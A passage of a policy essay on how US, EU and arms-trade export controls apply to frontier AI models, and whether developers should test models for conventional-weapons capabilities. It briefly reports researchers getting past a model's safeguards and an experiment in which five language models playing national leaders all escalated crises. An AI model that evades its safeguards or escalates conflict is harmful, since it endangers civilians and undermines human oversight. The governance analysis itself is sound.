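BIS was concerned about conventional warfare as well as biological weapons and cyberattacks. It said it had first restricted exports of advanced chips in 2022 because foreign armed forces would use AI to make faster and more accurate decisions, plan operations and improve autonomous systems. But the rule used training compute as a "reasonable proxy" for performance and didn't require tests of any of these abilities. BIS said it would consider better measures as they became available.

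The rule included one comparison of capabilities. A closed model was exempt if its training took fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model on a set of widely used benchmarks. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download. As open models improved, the rule would have covered fewer closed ones. But general benchmarks are a poor guide to how well a model can plan strikes, and two models with the same average score could differ greatly in how well they find vehicles in satellite images.

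Published weights were exempt from the control. BIS knew of no open model above the threshold, and it judged that the benefits to small companies and independent researchers outweighed the risks. Someone could also train a published model further, by up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations and in some cases more, without making it subject to the control. This allowance was meant for beneficial fine-tuning, but it would have been just as useful to a contractor adapting an open model to pick targets.

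The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) confirms that the entry for model weights was also removed. Since then, American dual-use controls have had no entry written for the weights of general-purpose models.

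### Controlling computing power instead

The November 2026 rule controls the computing power that developers need to train and run models. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know the chips are going to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. It applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting one customer's work between two connected sites. A data centre that starts serving such customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence. Software that recommends products or videos to customers is exempt.

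BIS lists "advanced conventional weapons" among what foreign companies could develop with this computing power. This acknowledges the risk more plainly than anything in the California or New York laws. But a data centre can comply by checking who owns its customers and how many chips they use, and nobody has to examine the resulting models.

The United States has also loosened some of its export controls on chips. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register lets officials consider, case by case, licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to users in China.

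### The end-use rules that remain

The main military rule is section 744.21 of the regulations, BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*. It defines a military end user as a country's armed forces, national police or government intelligence bodies, or anyone whose work is intended to support a military end use. Military end use includes building an item into a weapon and anything that "supports or contributes to" the operation, development or production of military equipment. Using a model to write flight software for a military drone would fit that definition, and using one to choose targets for a missile battery probably would too.

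The rule is stricter for some countries than for others. For Russia and Belarus, it covers any item under BIS's authority, so a developer needs a licence to send unpublished weights to the Russian army, and BIS will normally refuse. For China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua and Venezuela, it covers only the items listed in BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744*, which probably doesn't include model weights that lack their own control-list entry. Sending such weights to an ordinary Chinese army unit might therefore need no licence under this rule, unless BIS had informed the developer otherwise.

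BIS sets a stricter rule for military intelligence in section 744.22, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*. The rule covers any item, for China as well as Russia and several other countries, and names bodies such as Russia's GRU.

Section 744.6 restricts people instead of items. "US persons", who include American citizens and companies, may not support military-intelligence work in the same countries without a licence (eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations). This matters for AI because people can help by giving advice or doing engineering work without shipping anything. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed extending the limits to support for ordinary foreign armed forces and their arms production. As of August 2026, BIS does not appear to have adopted that proposal.

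BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) explained how these rules apply to the training of models. A company may need a licence to supply chips to a cloud provider if it knows that the provider will train a model for a company from China or another embargoed country, and that someone will use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An American engineer who helps with the training may need a licence under the same conditions. BIS added that it could blacklist foreign companies for training such models even if they had broken no American rule.

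The guidance comes close to regulating a model's military purpose, but a general-purpose model often has no particular purpose during training. If a customer tells its cloud provider that it is building a chatbot, the provider has little to report, even if the chatbot later proves good at planning air strikes. The guidance also does not cover conventional weapons held by ordinary armed forces.

### When is a hosted service an export?

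Sending a model's weights to another country is an export, but it is much less clear whether a developer exports anything when it keeps the weights in its own country and lets a foreign user query the model. The AI Diffusion Rule deliberately put no new restrictions on this kind of access.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in an "is informed" letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality. "Is informed" letters usually concern dealings with particular companies, and *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) calls the breadth of this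 one unprecedented.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that the order was lawful. American rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a chatbot's user sees only answers, not the weights or source code, and BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service its regulations don't cover. The letter relied on the military-intelligence rule but included no explanation of what military-intelligence use the models had made possible.

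The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers to an enormous number of questions. If access lets a rival copy the model's abilities, it starts to resemble a transfer. The essay answers that people can also, with difficulty, work back from a finished program to its source code, yet the rule on releases inside the country still leaves out finished programs. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein raised another theory, that a single answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. That would fit a chatbot that explained missile guidance, but the order targeted whole models, not particular answers. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, puts the government's case more broadly: export controls have always covered intangible technology,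 and a frontier model is exactly the sort of dual-use capability they exist for.

The courts may not settle the matter soon. A lawsuit over the order was filed on 23 June, but a week later the department told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence (Cyber Security News, 2026).

The export order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Before the model returned, the Commerce Department's AI laboratory tested the model's new safety filter, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. An export order can evidently put a developer under great pressure to accept testing. In this case the worry was that the model would find and exploit software flaws, so nothing in the episode suggests that anyone examined targeting or drones. The test also depended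 on officials hearing about a particular weakness, which is a haphazard way to choose what to test.

### Arms-traffic rules and controlled technical data

Weapons come under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers. ITAR covers everything on the US Munitions List, along with "technical data", roughly the information someone needs to design, build, operate or repair a listed weapon. Giving technical data to a foreigner counts as an export, even within the United States. ITAR also controls "defence services", such as helping a foreign army develop a weapon.

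A model's answer could in principle be technical data under the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). For example, a foreign engineer might ask a chatbot to correct the guidance software of a military rocket and receive a working correction. An American consultant who provided the same correction would probably need a licence. But ITAR excludes information in the public domain and general engineering principles taught in universities. A model may combine many public facts into an unpublished design, and it is unsettled whether that design is still public information. It is also unclear whether the developer has exported the answer or the user has in effect produced it with a tool.

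This uncertainty gives developers some reason to test whether their models can produce technical data, so that they don't export it by accident. ITAR doesn't require them to check in advance, though, and a company might prefer not to have a record showing that its public chatbot can design missile parts.

Export controls apply more clearly to models that a company builds for military work. Software directly related to a listed weapon is controlled, and the Munitions List has long included flight-control systems that let drones operate as a swarm. If a contractor fine-tunes a model on controlled weapons data, users might also be able to extract that data by asking the right questions. ITAR applies in both cases because of the weapon or the data, so a model that learned to coordinate drones from ordinary programming textbooks may have the same ability as controlled swarm software without being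 controlled.

### The EU's military end-use clause

The list of controlled items in the EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation has no entry based on an AI model's general abilities or training compute. Under Article 4, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if the national authorities tell it that the item is or may be intended for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. If the exporter knows of such a use, it must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. Russia is under such an embargo. China's status is less certain, because the EU's 1989 embargo on China was a political declaration.

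The EU's definition of military end use is narrower than the American one. It covers building an item into listed military equipment, and using production, test or analytical equipment to develop, make or maintain such equipment. A model built into a drone's control system fits the first use. A model that ranks targets at headquarters may fit neither, since the definition doesn't mention operating weapons. National authorities could ask an exporter what its model can do before they decide on a licence, but Article 4 doesn't require them to ask, or require the exporter to test the model.

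Because the EU Dual-Use Regulation governs trade, it has no equivalent of the AI Act's exclusion for defence. Article 4 of the regulation can cover an unlisted item because of its military use, whereas military use takes an AI system out of the AI Act.

### Published weights, compute and Chinese models

The American dual-use rules do not cover published software, and neither do the end-use rules, because they apply only to items under BIS's authority. A developer that emails its model's weights to a Russian drone unit commits an offence, but one that posts them on a public website, where the unit can download them, has probably broken no dual-use rule. The exception for published software protects free speech and open research, so a government could not easily remove it for models alone. In the United States, an attempt would probably face a First Amendment challenge.

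Training compute is also a poor measure of military capability. The small models that steer drones need very little of it, and fine-tuning can add a military skill to a large model with a tiny fraction of the compute originally used to train it. As training methods improve, developers reach the same level of ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more of the models it was set to cover.

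Kimi K3, the Chinese model in Anthropic's photograph test, has downloadable weights, so an armed group can obtain it without an American licence. Even the AI Diffusion Rule would not have covered it, because the rule exempted published weights. BIS accepted that foreign models would keep improving and would make controls on models behind the frontier ineffective.

Supporters can defend export controls even if the controls are imperfect. BIS argued that delaying the spread of model weights is worthwhile because it gives people time to study each generation of models and develop safeguards. It also pointed out that a single theft could give a terrorist group all of a model's abilities permanently. The best closed model in the photograph test was far more accurate than Kimi K3, which suggests that keeping the strongest weights at home still denies adversaries some capability. Khawam maintains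 that controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

Chips are the most obvious target for export controls. They are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and both training and large-scale use require a lot of them. I think chips are the strongest part of the case for controls, though restricting them works much better against a state that wants to train a frontier model than against ten people who want to run a downloaded one.

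The argument from delay also depends on somebody using the time to examine the models. Developers and governments do this for biological and cyber risks, but a year's delay achieves less for conventional weapons if nobody tests the models for those capabilities during that year.

### The example model

Suppose that an American company develops the example model.

If a Russian officer opens an account with the public service, form (a), the company probably does not export the model by answering the officer's questions, although a particular answer about a weapon might be technical data. The limits on US persons cover services, so if the company knows that the officer works for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, it needs a licence or must close the account. An officer in an ordinary artillery unit would probably be outside those limits, though American sanctions might still apply.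 The case of the Chinese air-defence researcher described by Anthropic is harder, because a military academy is not obviously an intelligence organisation.

Delivering form (b) to the Pentagon is normally not an export, but sending the weights to the British defence ministry is, and the military fine-tuning could bring the model under ITAR. The State Department would then have to approve the sale, and it could ask for test results first. Its usual concerns would be who receives the model and whether they might pass it on. If the fine-tuning involved no controlled data and tied the model to no listed weapon, the company could argue that it was selling ordinary software to an ally, for which it probably needs no licence.

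The dual-use rules stop applying to form (c) as soon as the company publishes the weights. They could apply again if an American contractor privately fine-tunes the weights for a foreign army, because the fine-tuned version is new and unpublished. The contractor needs a licence to send that version to a Russian customer. Neither an armed group that fine-tunes the weights itself nor a Chinese company that publishes a similar model needs anyone's permission.

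## Should the rules follow a model's purpose or its capabilities?

A government can exempt its army's use of AI from civilian law and still require developers to test what their models could do in a war. The arguments for exempting defence are about how armed forces use AI, so they don't apply to testing the capabilities of a model that nobody has yet put to a particular use.

### The argument for exempting military purposes

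Voters hold the government, not a product regulator, responsible for defence. If a regulator could delay an air-defence system over incomplete paperwork, it would share control of the country's defence without having to answer for the result. The EU also faces a constitutional obstacle because its treaties leave national security to the member states. Emanuele Gambula of Lexify told Tech Policy Press that the EU therefore cannot copy the Pentagon's centralised oversight.

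A civilian regulator would also struggle to assess military systems. To judge a targeting system, its staff would need to know what the army's sensors can and can't detect and how an enemy might hide from them, and each additional person who knows this could leak it.

Product-safety law is a poor fit for weapons because it is meant to stop products from hurting people. The law of war has rules made for weapons. A commander who had to follow both sets of rules could have contradictory duties.

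Lawful defence is also a legitimate use of AI. Ukraine benefits when its software finds Russian vehicles, and a law that treated this capability only as a danger might drive away suppliers whose work most Ukrainians want. A country that limits its own forces may worry that its rivals won't do the same. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges this worry but favours more regulation.

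Together these are good reasons to leave an army's use of AI to defence law, but they don't show that lighter rules make a country safer. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that if the United States accepts lower safety thresholds to adopt AI faster, it may weaken its own forces, because adversaries can exploit the flaws.

### The argument for testing capabilities

A school, an army and an armed group can all run the same model weights. Before release, only the developer has everything needed for a good test: the weights, a version without safeguards, the training records and the power to delay the release.

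Customers declare their purposes only when they buy or start using a product, and they can change them without telling anyone. Outsiders may also be unable to tell the purpose from the model itself. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), which examines how easily states could tell civilian models from military ones, predicts that the two will be similar in science, engineering and military research.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable instrument exists for AI, so it is very hard to check what a foreign army does with a model. Developers can avoid this problem by testing a model before release, because the test doesn't depend on access to any army.

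Capability-based rules have weaknesses too. They make developers spend money studying uses that most customers will never attempt, and they usually rely on a crude proxy for capability to decide which models are covered. Khlaaf and colleagues objected in 2024 that the compute threshold in President Biden's executive order left out almost every existing model, including those that armed forces were already using. A rule triggered by test results would be more accurate, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether the rule applied to it.

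### Why the exemption does not settle what developers should test

The step from "military use is exempt" to "developers need not test military capabilities" fails for civilian models:

1. The reasons for exempting defence concern a state's armed forces. Ministers answer for them, their work requires secrecy, and defending the country is lawful.
2. These reasons don't apply to a stranger who opens an account on the public service, form (a) of the example model, or downloads the weights, form (c). No minister answers for an armed group that plans to bomb a market.
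3. Developers assess civilian models partly to find out what such strangers could do with them. They do this in their own laboratories, before release.
4. To check whether a model helps untrained people build a weapon, a developer doesn't have to inspect an army, learn its plans or refuse to sell to it.
5. The exemption is therefore no reason to leave conventional weapons out of the assessment. Anyone who wants to leave them out needs another argument, such as cost or low risk.

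Governments already make this distinction for explosives. Armies store and use explosives under their own rules, while civilian law in many countries restricts who can buy the chemicals used to make bombs. These restrictions do not interfere with armies.

The reasoning is less convincing for form (b), the version made for a defence ministry, because a regulator that demanded that version's test results would learn something about the ministry's abilities. The developer could avoid most of this problem by testing the shared model before any military fine-tuning.

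*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities and calls military risks an important part of AI safety governance, but it examines only non-military settings. That limit is reasonable for a research project. A safety team that adopted it would still have to decide what to do about civilians who use a civilian chatbot to plan a bombing, since that would not ordinarily count as a military setting.

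### Objections to a conventional-weapons domain

**There is no agreed threshold of harm.** Almost nobody should get help with a biological weapon, but armies lawfully buy help with conventional weapons, which range in destructive power from pistols to ballistic missiles. Evaluation methods are immature even for risks already on the lists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a federal proposal for relying on evaluation methods that don't yet exist, including metrics for loss of control.

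The best reply is that a threshold can specify a user and a task. For example, a developer could test whether untrained people complete a harmless version of a guidance problem much more often with the model than with ordinary software. Legislators have accepted vaguer standards for other risks. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act, a developer's precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a comparison that nobody can make precisely. Developers could also start measuring before anyone agrees on a threshold, though a bad result would not oblige them to do anything until there was one.

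**Published results could help adversaries.** A public ranking of models by their skill at planning strikes would help anyone choosing a model for that purpose. But a developer can publish that it ran a test, and whether the model passed, without publishing the tasks or scores. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents broad trends from two years of testing in areas critical to national security. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that governments can also agree on standards for military AI without disclosing sensitive details, with each government testing its own systems.

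Secrecy can also go too far. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. Five Democratic senators had already complained that the standards for judging a model's national-security risk were opaque, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office. The administration could publish the list of subjects tested and still keep the questions secret to protect the test.

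Some tests require classified knowledge to design, such as a test of whether a model could help defeat a particular radar. Such knowledge matters much less for testing what armed groups could do, because they mostly have none, so a realistic test would use public information. For tests that do require classified knowledge, governments have suitable experts. The US TRAINS taskforce began with the Defense Department and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, and by May 2026 it included participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

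Public tests on military subjects usually measure how a model behaves when it is in charge, rather than how much it helps a person who is in charge. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) has a category for autonomous weapons and strategic instability, which includes accidental escalation and the loss of human oversight. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises, and all five showed escalation.

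**Developers cannot remove a model's military skills and keep its general ones.** A model that plans delivery routes well will probably also be better at planning a raid. *The GPT Dilemma* suggests steering development so that models are less versatile in military work than in the economy, but it is hard to see how anyone would do this for planning or programming.

A developer can still measure a skill that it cannot remove. Developers already test for biological risk, which presents the same difficulty. But the objection does limit how a developer should respond to a bad result. A filter that blocked everything useful for a drone would also block farmers and film crews, so the developer might do better to monitor accounts, restrict access to its most capable version or withhold the weights.

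The hardest objection to answer is that **CBRN and cyber risks deserve priority**. A few people with a pathogen could kill millions, far more than they could kill with rockets. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes a comment that helping cyber and CBRN novices increases "tail risk", the chance of rare but extreme harm. Testing staff are also scarce, so testing for drone risks leaves less time to test for virus risks.

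But a developer can give one risk priority without ignoring the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model adds a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people, and a 1 in 10 yearly chance of a bombing that kills 100. That is an expected 100 deaths a year from the pandemic and 10 from the bombing, so the developer should put most of its effort into biology and some into bombs. A short screening test for conventional weapons, followed by a longer one only if the results were worrying, would take little effort away from biological testing.

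### Who would test, and what would follow?

The reform proposals differ in who runs the test and what happens after it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is the most detailed proposal for developers' frameworks.

| Proposal | Who tests | What triggers the test | Who sees the result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
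| A conventional-weapons domain in developers' frameworks, if added to ARI's blueprint | The developer, with federal examiners checking | Having trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations, and spending at least $100 million a year on training | The public, for released models; examiners see more | The developer must act at the thresholds in its framework or face penalties |
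| Classified testing by a public institute, as at CAISI | Government experts | An agreement with the developer; some bills would make testing compulsory | The government and the developer | Voluntary improvements, unless a law adds penalties |
| A catch-all harm clause | Depends on the law; the clause itself creates no test | A serious harm that is not on the list | Usually a regulator, and perhaps a court | An order to halt or withdraw the model, if the law provides for one |
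| The functional definition of Simmons-Edler and colleagues | Each government, using shared standards | AI is essential to a military system and contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force | The government that owns the system | Stricter oversight of that system |

ARI's list of mandatory risks comes closest to including conventional weapons, because it adds explosives to CBRN. That would cover help with a large bomb, but less obviously software that guides a rocket or picks targets. The regulator could add domains but not remove any that Congress had written into the law. ARI says it chose the domains with developers' current testing abilities in mind, which may explain why the list goes no further.

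Gupta and Reddie support military benchmarks and would apply them to small, specialised models as well as to the frontier models that meet ARI's compute threshold. Companies have mostly left out the military domain without arguing against including it.

An easier reform would require developers to explain which risks they leave out and why. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* already grades companies on this, and it gave one company 0% because its framework offered no reason for excluding chemical, nuclear and radiological risks or manipulation. Published lists of risks could show developers what they need to explain. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) quotes a list from MIT that includes autonomous weapons and explosives, whereas the weapons-related evaluations in OpenAI's framework cover cybersecurity and chemical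 and biological weapons. Even if a company gave a weak reason for an omission, a regulator or journalist could challenge it.

Classified testing has made more progress. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers can hand over models with reduced safeguards, and evaluators can test them in classified environments and give feedback through TRAINS. Any changes to the models are voluntary.

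President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, also relies on voluntary participation and explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Its testing provisions focus on cyber capabilities, and the framework that followed in August tests models' ability to hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

Two bipartisan bills in Congress would make testing compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in September. It would require developers to let the National Security Agency check, before release, whether powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would give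 the job to the Energy Department. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, that bill would require tests for dangerous behaviour in general and fine companies that don't comply at least $1 million a day. This wording seems to leave more room for tests to cover conventional weapons than the Gottheimer–Lawler list does.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would put federal examiners inside the leading companies and create hazard levels, like those for nuclear sites and biological laboratories, for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It would also require independent, weapons-style testing of AI for high-risk military missions. A chatbot that helped civilians build a guided rocket could still fall outside both sets of tests, because the examiners would look for catastrophic misuse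 and the military testers would look at safety and reliability.

A catch-all clause, like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, avoids the need to predict every danger. Under ARI's version, examiners would have to report any imminent risk of severe harm that the existing standards missed. The government could then halt the model, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court for an extension. The clause would help once someone had noticed a danger, but it would not make anyone look for one, so examiners who never tested for weapons capabilities would have little to report.

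The FRONTIER Act's list of catastrophic risks has no catch-all category, and the Act's rulemaking section does not let officials add to the list. It does let an official raise the compute and revenue thresholds, which would reduce the number of companies covered. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act had supporters in both parties, including Representatives Scott Franklin and Scott Peters, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours.

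### A definition based on what a system does

Simmons-Edler and colleagues would apply stricter oversight to a military system if it needs AI to work, the AI brings risks such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar terrain, and the AI contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force. Their definition applies whether or not a human approves the decision, so it covers a headquarters system that ranks targets for an officer, which the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons probably leaves out.

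They propose that a voluntary group of states write the test standards and keep revising them, because a treaty would soon be out of date. They also want a ban on AI that gives orders to human soldiers. They expect objections from defenders of current policy, who think the Pentagon's directive is sufficient, and from the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots, which want prohibitions. Fujimoto and Benz share the view that AI researchers should take a larger part in setting such limits, but they define military AI as systems that states' armed forces develop or use, which leaves out armed groups.

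The functional definition would improve testing of form (b) but do little about forms (a) and (c). A public chatbot has no role in lethal force when its developer releases it, and it might never acquire one if it only helps someone write a drone's software. The definition is a better way to govern a use, but the model still needs a separate test.

Khlaaf and colleagues suggest a more radical solution: keeping military AI separate from commercial models and removing personal data from commercial training data. If armies used only their own models, a law that sorted AI by purpose would work much better. Removing personal data might also make models worse at identifying people. But it would not affect their ability to write guidance code, and armed groups would still use commercial models. The Pentagon is also moving away from separation by buying commercial models for most of its staff.

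The most practical approach would combine a short screening test by the developer, a classified test by a public institute if the result is worrying, and the functional definition for systems that armies use. Mills reported in September that none of the year's main federal AI bills had reached a floor vote, so compulsory testing may be some way off. CAISI could start testing without a new law, because it already has agreements with developers and conventional military capabilities are on the TRAINS list. It may have started already, but *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* noted in May that TRAINS had not disclosed which benchmarks it would use.
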